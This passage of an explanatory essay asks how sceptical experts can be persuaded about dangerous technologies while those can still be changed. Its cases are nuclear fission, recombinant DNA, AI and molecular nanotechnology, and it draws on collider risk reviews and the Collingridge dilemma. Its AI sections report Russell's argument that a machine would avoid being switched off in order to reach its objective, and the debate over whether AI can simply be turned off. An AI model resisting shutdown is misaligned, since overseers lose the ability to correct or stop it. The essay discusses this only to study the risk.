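# Persuading sceptical experts about a dangerous technology before it matures

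## What would it mean to persuade sceptical experts in time?

Persuading sceptical experts about a dangerous technology means getting the specialists best placed to shape it to take its dangers seriously while they can still change what they build, fund and publish. Physicists faced this problem with nuclear fission in the 1930s, and biologists faced it in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. It has come up again with artificial intelligence and with mirror life (so far hypothetical bacteria whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones). In all four fields, a few people warned of a danger before any disaster had happened, and had to make their case to colleagues who knew the subject as well as they did.

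A sceptical expert is a specialist in the relevant field who thinks the technology is impossible, far off, harmless or easy to control, or who thinks it is too early to discuss its dangers. Sceptical experts are sometimes right, so the term does not imply that they are wrong.

A technology is mature when it works and many people can use or copy it without new research. It is malleable while its course is still easy to change, because little money, infrastructure or prestige depends on it. A technology can stop being malleable well before it matures. In 1944 the American atomic bomb project had no working bomb, but a wartime government had committed itself to building one, and a physicist with doubts could do little to redirect the project. To be in time, persuasion may therefore have to happen years before the technology works. But harms are also hardest to foresee while a technology is malleable,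 a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

### Why the experts matter

Specialists decide a good deal about a technology before any law governs it. They choose which experiments to run, review one another's grant applications and train future researchers. They are also the people governments ask whether a danger is real.

Experts' influence is easiest to document where it affects funding. In 1975 biologists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the US National Institutes of Health then made following the guidelines a condition of funding.

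The same essay, from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives two examples of governments and institutions leaving specialists to judge a danger. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that a single atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A small circle of scientists and officials probably weighed that risk and decided how to respond, and the public learned of it only many years later. In 1999, media reports raised the possibility that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists for a report. In either case, anyone who wanted a different decision had to convince the physicists or whoever picked them. Adrian Kent, a physicist who criticised the collider reports, wanted people to agree on acceptable limits of risk well in advance, in a debate that included experts with no stake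 in the experiment.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) looked for episodes in which private actors restrained a technology with little help from government, and found six that resembled AI development. Restraint seemed more likely when credentialed scientists supported it, when gatekeepers such as journals did, when the field was small, and when the risk was salient. Governments usually stepped in afterwards. Six cases are thin evidence for any one of these factors, but where scientists acted first, they had a chance to shape the problem that officials later took over.

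The influence of teaching is harder to measure. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* treats the governance of science as a broad set of social and technical processes that steer technology, including research culture. That seems right, since doctoral students learn from their supervisors which worries are respectable, but the argument is general and includes no estimate of the size of the effect.

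### Five kinds of scepticism

An expert may dismiss a warning for any of five reasons, and answering one does little to address the others. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected examples of most of these reasons from his own field in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

Some experts believe the technology is impossible. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the foremost nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who looked to the atom for power was talking "moonshine". The next day, as Russell retells it, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A sceptic like Rutherford needs to see a physical mechanism by which one reaction could set off more. Describing how terrible a bomb would be won't persuade him, because he doesn't believe one can be built. If an expert gives no reason for thinking a technology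 impossible, it is fair to ask for one. Russell quotes a report by AI100, a long-running study of AI, which called superhuman robots probably not even possible. He found no argument for this in the report, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain.

Others grant that the technology may come but say that it is far off. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared fear of superintelligent machines to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The reply can accept the sceptic's date and ask whether it leaves enough time to prepare. Russell's example is an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody knows how long a defence would take to build. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, expects preparation to be slow, since laws, regulators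 and treaties take many years and sometimes decades. An expert who expects thirty years of warning and five years of preparation can reasonably wait, but a distant date doesn't justify waiting without an estimate of how long preparation will take. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* made roughly that complaint against the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Experts' dates are also uncertain. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, admits that before ChatGPT he and most of his colleagues thought such abilities were decades off.

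An expert may also believe that the technology would work and do no harm. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. To answer this kind of objection, the warner has to trace how the technology working as intended would lead to damage, step by step, so that the expert can say which step fails. A mechanism or a timetable for the technology doesn't do this. Russell argues that a machine cannot reach its objective if someone turns it off, so avoiding the off switch becomes a subgoal of almost any objective we give it. LeCun can dispute the middle step of that argument, and both sides can at least see where they disagree.

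Another position is that people could keep the technology under control, which in AI usually takes the form "we can always just switch it off". The useful response is to ask who would operate the control and under what conditions it would fail. Russell compares switching off a superintelligent machine to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares, which is correct advice but no help against a better player. The psychologist Steven Pinker had in mind a social control, the safety culture of advanced societies, and Russell answered that such a culture consists of people pointing out ways for things to fail. This is perhaps the easiest of the five positions to test, since someone who trusts a safeguard can usually describe it.

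Finally, an expert who accepts the facts may still say that the matter is not the profession's job, or that it is too early to discuss it. Around 2005, some astronomers and enthusiasts in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence wanted to deliberately send messages into space. The writer David Brin and others asked for a conference on the risks, and by Brin's account most of the community ignored them. Bengio says people asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it drew attention away from the harms AI already causes. He replied that nobody tries to silence talk of climate change for the sake of child labour. That is a fair objection to being asked to keep quiet, but it leaves open whether public attention is scarce. More evidence of danger would not overcome either kind of resistance. A reply has to address the downsides of the discussion and who will decide if the experts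 decline to.

Experts can hold several of these positions at once. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% of respondents thought it was too far away to worry about. 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 35% agreed that we can always turn our AIs off. Yet 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 42% and 77% add up to 119%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have thought both that AGI is too distant to worry about and that researchers should be concerned. Arguing with those people about dates would have addressed the wrong issue. Field also found that people who thought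 the risks were overstated were more likely to believe that we can always turn AIs off, so an expert who gives up one of these beliefs may still rely on the other. Only about a tenth of the people he approached replied, so the percentages describe the respondents more reliably than the profession as a whole.

Other writers group the objections differently. Field, following Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), separated objections about priorities from technical ones. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* also has five groups, such as "Fizzlers" and "Solvabilists", but it includes only positions that would remove the worry if they were true. "It is not our job" falls outside that scheme because it would not remove the worry, though it can end a conversation as quickly as a claim about physics.

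### From belief to outcome

Even when the right answer reaches the right sceptic, several things must still happen before it can persuade them. Planners of public-health campaigns have long used a model from the psychologist William McGuire in which people must notice a message, then understand it, then accept it, and some drop out at every stage. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* used it to keep expectations modest for a campaign to get American children exercising. The longer version summarised by The Communication Initiative has twelve steps, each of which depends on success at all the steps before it.

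McGuire's steps stop at the behaviour of the person who heard the message. For a dangerous technology that is about halfway, and the chain has to run on to the technology itself:

1. The expert listens.
2. The expert's belief changes.
3. The expert's own work changes.
4. Colleagues and funders follow.
5. The technology's course changes before it matures.

In the dispute over sending messages to the stars, persuasion failed at an early step. Brin's side eventually got a hearing at conferences in 2010 and 2015, but neither conference reached agreement. A committee's proposal to leave such decisions to an international body never got past a draft, and a transmission went out as late as 2017.

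If each of the five links had an independent 60% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The 60% is invented, but it is generous for a sceptical audience.

| Invented case | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|
| All five links at 60% | 8% |
| One link raised to 90%, four at 60% | 12% |
| All five links at 80% | 33% |
| One link down to 10%, four at 60% | 1% |

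Doing very well at one link therefore helps little if another fails. A persuader with limited time should look for the weakest link, which may well not be the argument. Field's survey gives a rough idea of how many people drop out at the very start. He emailed 1,090 people, 111 took part, and 87, about 8% of the total, got past a short reading to the last part of the questionnaire. Those 87 had only begun the chain, though answering a survey is a poor stand-in for listening to a warning.

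The multiplication is exact if each 60% is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier ones held, but it misleads when someone estimates each link separately and the links share a cause. Suppose a field is equally likely to be receptive, with every link at 90%, or hostile, with every link at 30%. Each link still averages 60%. But the whole chain holds 59% of the time in a receptive field and almost never in a hostile one, which comes to about 30% overall, nearly four times the first estimate. A warning event, meaning an accident or sudden advance that makes the danger visible without argument, could make a field receptive by acting on every link at once.

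Dependence can also lower the total. A researcher who resigns out of fear has changed her own work completely, but she may have lost influence over colleagues and funders by leaving. If that lowers the link to colleagues from 60% to 20%, the total drops from 8% to under 3%.

Approaching more experts helps with only some of the links. If ten experts, independently of one another, each have a 60% chance at each step of listening, changing their belief and changing their own work, the chance that at least one completes all three is about 91%. But the last two links depend on the field as a whole, and if they stay at 60% each, the overall chance cannot exceed 36% no matter how many experts are persuaded.

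This account treats persuasion as an orderly sequence, which is open to doubt. In *From awareness to behaviour*, Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) studied an Australian campaign on overweight and obesity. They note that campaigns commonly rely on models of this type, but that researchers have rarely tested them. People sometimes change their behaviour first, for example because a funder requires it, and come to believe in the reason later. The sequence is most useful as a list of possible points of failure to check when an attempt at persuasion has had no effect.

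### The test of success

Showing that persuasion worked requires establishing what somebody did differently, when they did it, and what would have happened otherwise. A signature on an open letter or a shift in a survey is evidence about the early steps between persuasion and action. It becomes evidence of success only when a researcher stops an experiment, a funder adds a condition to a grant, or an author withholds a paper.

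The counterfactual effect of persuasion is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a laboratory drops a risky project after a colleague's warning, but had a 50% chance of dropping it anyway for lack of money. If the warning raised that chance to 70%, its effect was 20 percentage points. Public alarm about the collider at Brookhaven led to a physicists' report that might never have existed otherwise. The report came only a year before the collider began to run, and the alarm seems to have had almost no effect on the technology's course. That is not a failure if the physicists were right that the danger was negligible.

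We can only estimate the answer to the third question, because we can't rerun history. The usual method is to look for other causes that would have led to the same result. Katja Grace did this for Szilard's efforts in a study summarised in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. She judged that he had probably slowed the German bomb project, but that this may have mattered little because the project lagged for unrelated reasons. Both findings are needed, because he changed what other physicists published even if that made little difference to the outcome.

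The test also separates whether the persuasion worked from whether the warning was true, so a campaign can pass even if the danger turns out to be small. Paul Berg, who chaired the committee that asked for a pause in some recombinant DNA research in 1974, said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but he still thought caution had been sensible given how little they knew.

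Delays add up along the chain, while probabilities multiply. If each link takes three years, five links take fifteen. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) also uses fifteen years as its threshold for early action. It looks for efforts made at least that long before the expected event, when credible scientists showed little concern and there was little chance to learn from feedback. Very few successes seem to fit that description. This may be because such efforts tend to fail or because hardly anyone has tried, and we can't tell which from a list of successes.

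## Why do experts dismiss dangers in their own field, and when are they right?

When Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in September 1933, he had good reasons from physics. The year before, two of his colleagues at Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had split lithium nuclei with protons fired from a machine. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more energy than the proton carried. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens explain in *Nuclear Fission* (1986). With protons of one million electron volts, the machine would use roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

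Accounts differ on what Rutherford ruled out. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report of the meeting, calls any hope of power from the atom "the merest moonshine". The version that Badash and colleagues quote applies only to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". That narrower claim was right, but the unqualified one proved wrong within ten years. The New York Herald Tribune's headline called an atom-powered world absurd.

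The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford was being candid. In a passage quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he suggests that Rutherford followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. This fits some of the evidence. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In *Lab Lib*, a review of a Rutherford biography, Perutz also calls it a myth that Rutherford foresaw no practical uses.

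Rutherford was as dismissive of atomic power in private as in public. He told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that he slept soundly, and that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. In January 1936 he told a public audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them cheaply, which he was unlikely to say if he was hiding those possibilities. He probably doubted that atomic power would come, and hedged. Still, an expert's public dismissal is weak evidence of what they would say in private.

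### Why dismissal comes easily

By 1933 physicists had been hearing alarms about the atom for thirty years. In 1903 Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives that might only be waiting for a detonator. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston raised the possibility of all the water on Earth detonating at once, but judged it too remote to take seriously. A physicist who had dismissed every such claim without examining it would have been right every time.

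Dismissing every alarm can look like good judgement even if some alarms are true. Suppose that one alarm in a hundred is true, that checking an alarm takes one unit of effort and always catches a real danger in time, and that missing a real danger does harm equal to 1,000 units of effort. An expert who dismisses everything is right 99% of the time, but over a hundred alarms this does 1,000 units of harm, while checking them all would take 100 units of effort. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that an alarm is true exceeds the effort of a check divided by the harm of a miss, which here is one in a thousand. Experts get little practice at this calculation, because their colleagues see correct dismissals all the time and a harmful one perhaps once in a career.

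Experts may also be judging something outside their expertise. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, points out that someone who knows all about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. Badash and colleagues similarly conclude that the physicists of 1939 had no special gift for foresight and needed help from other disciplines to assess what they had found. Their point applies better to predicting the consequences of a bomb than to determining whether one would work, which only physicists could do.

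Outsiders sometimes see further than experts, but Winston Churchill's forecast of nuclear energy is better evidence that physicists disagreed than that politicians make good forecasters. In late 1931, Churchill told magazine readers that scientists would surely find a way to release nuclear energy, and the biographer Graham Farmelo contrasted him with Rutherford in a lecture at Oxford. But Frederick Lindemann, the professor of physics at Oxford, had drafted Churchill's article.

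Sometimes the experts in any single discipline have too few of the facts to see the danger. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and seemed to be making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the uranium might instead be breaking into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed it up. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that one of the products was barium, whose atoms weigh little more than half as much as uranium's. They trusted their chemistry but hesitated to conclude that the uranium had split, because that contradicted everything known in nuclear physics. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained how a nucleus could stretch and split in two like a drop of liquid. Mirror biology later had a similar problem, because the chemists who might build mirror cells were not the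 people who studied immune defences.

Money and status give experts another reason to dismiss a danger. In the late 1920s Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, attacked Soddy and others for frightening people with talk of atomic explosions. Badash and colleagues think he was worried about public support for science. Yampolskiy accuses AI researchers of dismissing dangers because their salaries, stock options and reputations depend on the work continuing. He reports that senior researchers voiced concern about how a paper on deliberately malevolent AI might affect the field's funding.

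An interest of this kind explains why someone might want a belief to be true, but it doesn't make the belief false. People who warn for a living have interests too. Interests also don't fully predict opinions. AI Impacts notes that some of the experts who warn of catastrophe from AI have worked at the companies building it.

### The cost of taking a fringe idea seriously

Rutherford once feared for his reputation. According to Campbell's *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, Soddy recalled that when he told Rutherford in about 1901 that thorium was turning into another element, Rutherford shouted at him not to call it transmutation, because "They'll have our heads off as alchemists". Soddy told the story some fifty years later, so the wording may not be exact.

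The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that fear of losing standing can keep scientists from considering a topic fairly. His example in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at close to room temperature. Other laboratories failed to replicate the result, and the subject became notorious as bad science. Price says it fell into a "reputation trap", in which anyone who looks at a topic with an open mind loses standing as well. Scientists then ignore new results because they regard the field as pseudoscience, on the basis of replications that failed decades ago.

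Price's second step is to argue that even a low probability justifies a look if the idea being dismissed would be very valuable, or the danger very harmful. For cold fusion he suggests a threshold of 5%, which he considers generous to his opponents. He points out that when the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers about the evidence in 2004, a third found it at least somewhat convincing.

Cold fusion has not served Price well as an example. In 2015 he was impressed by reports of a reactor built by an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, and thought the field would soon be mainstream. Rossi's backers then refused to pay an $89 million success fee. He sued them and settled out of court, and a demonstration in Stockholm left Price with little confidence in the reactor. In 2021 a US government energy agency, ARPA-E, said that after more than thirty years the field still had no widely accepted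 experiment that anyone could repeat on demand. Price answers that a reckless driver is at fault even if nobody gets hurt. That is a fair point about how the critics behaved, but the reputation trap may still have done no harm in the case of cold fusion.

Price assumes that a false alarm does little harm. That is true if people respond only by reading some papers or repeating an experiment, but if they stop a line of research, they could prevent a new medicine from being developed. His reasoning therefore supports investigating a warning much more strongly than it supports a moratorium. It also sets no clear limit on which warnings deserve attention, because anyone can justify a less plausible one by describing a bigger disaster. Price admits he isn't sure how to rescue the good ideas without letting in a flood of bad ones.

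He is more convincing when he says that reputation is a poor substitute for examining the evidence. In 2011 he bet a dinner against a physicist friend who thought Rossi's reactor was less likely to be real than a report that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The friend trusted the neutrino result because respectable scientists had reported it. The result was wrong because someone on the team had not tightened an optical lead properly.

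### Sorting the objections

When a field has many sceptics, it helps to separate their arguments from their supposed motives. Yampolskiy tried to cover both for AI in 2021, listing about 35 objections under six headings: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical objections include "We can always just turn it off", and the ethical ones include "let the smarter beings win".

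Yampolskiy's classification of sceptics reflects his opposition to them. He compares "AI risk denial" to climate change denial and defines it as unwarranted doubt about a scientific consensus. That consensus is largely the view of AI safety researchers, most of whom entered the field because they were already worried. His six kinds of sceptic include non-experts, experts in the wrong subject, people who haven't read the literature and people with a conflict of interest, but he has no category for people who have read the best arguments and rejected them for a good reason.

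He is also inconsistent about credentials. He discounts the opinions of commentators without training in AI safety, but when sceptics complain that safety researchers can't code, he treats the complaint as bias. He does call the sceptics smart and ethical, and he accepts that doubt about superintelligence is more reasonable than doubt about existing systems. His list helps identify which objection somebody holds, but it is much less useful for judging whether the objection is any good.

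### Drexler, Smalley and the molecular assembler

In nanotechnology, a leader of the field did engage with a warning, but the debate ended anyway. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place. Some could build copies of themselves. He warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo".

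Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, replied in Scientific American in 2001 that such machines could never work. He argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" around each reaction, but that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler and his colleagues answered that they had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain machines that assemble molecules in a set order.

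In 2003 Smalley and Drexler debated molecular assemblers in Chemical & Engineering News. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme might do precise chemistry, but he thought it would need water, which would severely limit what it could build. Drexler said his machines would work without water, by holding and positioning the molecules mechanically. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of scaring children. Mainstream nanotechnology researchers went on to study new materials and electronics and largely ignored assemblers.

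More than twenty years later nobody has built an assembler, so Smalley's practical judgement has held up well. His claim that assemblers are impossible is less well supported. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might eventually achieve, and it recommended experiments. Chemists have since made a small artificial machine that joins amino acids in a set order, though it works slowly and in solution, and is far from what Drexler described. The absence of assemblers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because few laboratories have tried to build one. Drexler said in 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines, which reduced the concern about grey goo, the most frightening part of the warning. He and Smalley never settled their disagreement about the chemistry.

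### Fears that experts examined and rejected

Physicists have twice investigated a fear that their work might end the world, and then gone ahead. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the design of the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat, the fire would spread around the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the fire would go out.

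Manhattan Project scientists later disagreed about how certain it had been that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. According to AI Impacts, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had set a limit of about three chances in a million and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Bethe said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk of three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations. Bethe's physics was right, but secrecy prevented outsiders from checking it before the first test.

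The 1999 review of the Brookhaven collider was public and relied on more than theory. It looked mainly at "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. It argued that the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Depending on the assumptions, this put the upper limit on the chance of disaster between one in 100,000 and two in 100 billion. A separate report published by CERN, the European physics laboratory, used the rate of exploding stars to reach a limit of two in 100 million.

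Adrian Kent objected that a risk of two in 100 million, spread over six billion people, still allowed for 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. This is a good argument against calling the limit safe, as the CERN report did, but it treats an upper limit as an estimate. The physicists were saying the risk was at most that large, and they had theoretical reasons to think it was far smaller. The Brookhaven team had at first called its limits "a comfortable margin of error", but in the final version it said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, which was a question physics couldn't answer.

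A very small risk estimate is also only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The possible mistake then contributes a risk of one in a billion, fifty times the lowest Brookhaven limit. Good physicists make such mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, expected an explosion of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert.

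### How many alarms are false?

Nobody has a good count of how often warnings turn out to be groundless. The best-known attempt is in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). According to the figures usually quoted from it, researchers examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. Many of the others turned out to be real dangers or remained unresolved.

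Only four of the 88 cases that critics had picked out as false alarms (under 5%) really were false, so the critics seem to have been careless. This doesn't show that false alarms are rare, because the share of all alarms that are false could be far higher. If thousands of other warnings had been raised and forgotten, the 88 cases would look the same. The fear of igniting the atmosphere, for example, would probably not be on such a list, since it never led to a regulation that anyone could complain about.

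The subjects differ as well. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* highlights case studies from the volume, including mercury poisoning, pesticides and chemicals in plastics. Those products were already in use, so researchers could look for injured people and animals, which they can't do for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The volume is more useful as evidence about motives, because it found that scientists had played down risks, sometimes under pressure from vested interests.

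### Telling an informed dismissal from an unexamined one

Without a base rate, you have to judge a dismissal by the reasoning behind it. In 1934 someone asked the Russian physicist Lev Landau whether nuclear energy was science fiction. He said it looked that way with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". He gave his reason and named the discovery that would change his answer, which physicists made five years later.

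Millikan also had data, and his figures were sound, but they didn't support his conclusion that humans were powerless to do "any titanic physical damage". He relied on Aston's measurements, which showed that only the heaviest elements, less than 1% of all matter, would release energy by breaking apart. But 1% of the Earth's crust is an enormous amount of material, and Millikan had ignored the energy that light elements release when they fuse.

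Experts who make an informed dismissal address the mechanism the warner proposed, identify the step that fails, and say what finding would reopen the question. Bethe's calculation and the collider review did the first two. Smalley identified a step, but it belonged to a machine that Drexler said he wasn't proposing. An expert who only calls the warner a crank or an alarmist gives no information about the danger. A layperson can check for much of this by asking the expert to describe the warning in words the warner would accept, and to say what would change the expert's mind. Surveys such as Field's count how many experts dismiss a danger, but they can't show how many would pass that test.

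In some fields nobody can yet give an answer as good as Bethe's. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, and that the theory of intelligence is far less well founded than nuclear physics. In such a field, neither sceptics nor those warning them can establish how great the danger is. Either side may still have good reasons for its view, but confidence is harder to justify.

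Even an informed dismissal can go out of date. In January 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the release of atomic energy seemed. That was a reasonable summary of the evidence, but it held for only three years. Nobody had the job of watching for the kind of reaction Landau had described, though Szilard had started looking for one on his own.

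## Why try before the technology matures, and what does acting early cost?

An expert who finds a warning unconvincing can wait for better evidence, but it may arrive too late to be much use. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

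Collingridge's example was the motor car, which the philosopher Croy discusses in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it was still easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today anyone can see those effects, but changing the car is slow and expensive. The easy period was also short. The United States had about 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900 and almost 500,000 by 1910.

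### How entrenchment grows

Changing a technology is expensive partly because other technologies come to depend on it and must change too. A car that runs on a different fuel also needs different pumps and refineries. If people abandon the old fuel, the owners of its pumps and refineries lose the money they spent on them. Such losses are largest for big installations that take years to build, because their owners commit most of the money before anyone learns how well they work. Collingridge found this pattern in nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

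Users adapt as well. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast high demand to be safe and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then get used to the plentiful supply and use more, which seems to confirm the forecast. An expert who checked the figures would find good evidence that the country needed the power stations, partly because building them had raised demand.

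Experts' careers affect persuasion more directly. Collingridge thought experts tended to be too optimistic about technology because they served the large organisations and governments that commissioned their work. A single expert could also dominate a field. In the 1930s, the findings of the leading authority on lead in the environment determined the official limit for safe exposure, which was wrong.

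Rivalry between firms or states makes this worse. Competitors race to improve the same design and stop exploring alternatives. A scientist may then accept that a weapon is dangerous and still want to build it, because it would be more dangerous if only an enemy had it. Ten years earlier, the same scientist would have had no rival programme to worry about.

The people who gain from a technology also tend to organise before the people it harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that the benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread widely.

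### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct rather than trying to forecast better, because he thought nobody could reliably predict the effects of a new technology. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo. In practice this favours low fixed costs, several competing designs, and many small units rather than a few large ones.

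The same advice applies to restraints on a technology. A moratorium with an end date, or a funding rule that officials can relax, does less harm if the warning turns out to be false. American officials, for example, later relaxed the recombinant DNA rules. Such restraints are also easier to ask of a sceptic, who can agree to a one-year pause without agreeing that the danger is real.

Croy objects that correctability is expensive, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908, people who couldn't foresee air pollution couldn't estimate the cost of monitoring it either. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money spent on catching them is wasted. When a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be reasonable. And if people knew nothing about a technology's future, they would have no reason to prefer one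 path over another.

Croy proposes instead to include some correctable options among those under development, and to use whatever predictions are available, since there are usually some. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. He seems right about this, and it matters for anyone giving a warning because a warning is a prediction.

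Correctability also doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. Collingridge's answer was to avoid decisions that society can't take in small steps. If a technology could do irreversible harm the first time someone used it, that would mean not building it.

### When early action is worth its cost

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. Suppose a danger is real with probability *p* and would do 100 units of harm. Acting now costs 1 unit and has a 60% chance of preventing the harm. Waiting reveals whether the danger is real, but acting then costs 10 units and has only a 10% chance of working.

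Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Someone who acts now loses 1 whatever happens and, if the danger is real, has a 40% chance of losing another 100, so the expected loss is 1 + 40*p*. Someone who waits loses nothing if the danger is imaginary. If it is real, they lose 10 by acting late and still have a 90% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 100, the same as doing nothing. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 100*p*. Acting now is better whenever *p* exceeds one in sixty, or about 1.7%, so even an expert who is 95% sure that the danger is imaginary should support it.

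But suppose early action works only 5% of the time. The expected loss from acting rises to 1 + 95*p*, and the threshold rises to 20%. The expert who is 95% sure should then wait, even though the danger is still as likely and as harmful. The five-link chain described earlier, in which each link had a 60% chance of holding, had about an 8% chance of success, which would put the threshold at about 13%. The case for early action therefore depends on whether early persuasion works, which better evidence of the danger can't establish.

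Whether to act now also depends on how well late action works. If late action still cost 10 but worked 90% of the time, the expected loss from waiting would be only 20*p*. The table shows how high *p* must be for acting now to be better, assuming that people whose early action fails can still act late.

| | Late action works 10% of the time | Late action works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early action works 60% of the time | 1.7% | 8.3% |
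| Early action works 5% of the time | 20% | Never better |

A cost of 1 might be about right for a conference or a study, but it is probably too low for a halt to research. If acting early cost 10, for instance because it delayed a useful medicine, the first threshold would rise from 1.7% to about 17%. However, the example favours waiting in one respect, because it assumes that clear evidence arrives before the harm, and sometimes the disaster itself is the first clear evidence.

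Collingridge would have rejected the whole calculation. He thought that people making early decisions know too little to put a number on *p*, and Genus and Stirling agree that combining such unknowns into probabilities is misleading. Nobody can measure *p* for a technology that doesn't exist, but the calculation can still show whether a disagreement about *p* matters. Suppose a sceptic puts the danger at 5% and the person warning about it puts it at 30%. If early action works 60% of the time, both should support it, and they don't need to agree about the danger first. If it works only 5% of the time, whether to act depends on whose estimate of the danger is right.

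### Which work to do early

Some kinds of work gain from being done early and others lose, a distinction the example leaves out. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate them in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

Ord's main reason for waiting is that we are "nearsighted" about time. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help, so the same effort can be better aimed later. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different risk was more serious, that regulation mattered more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

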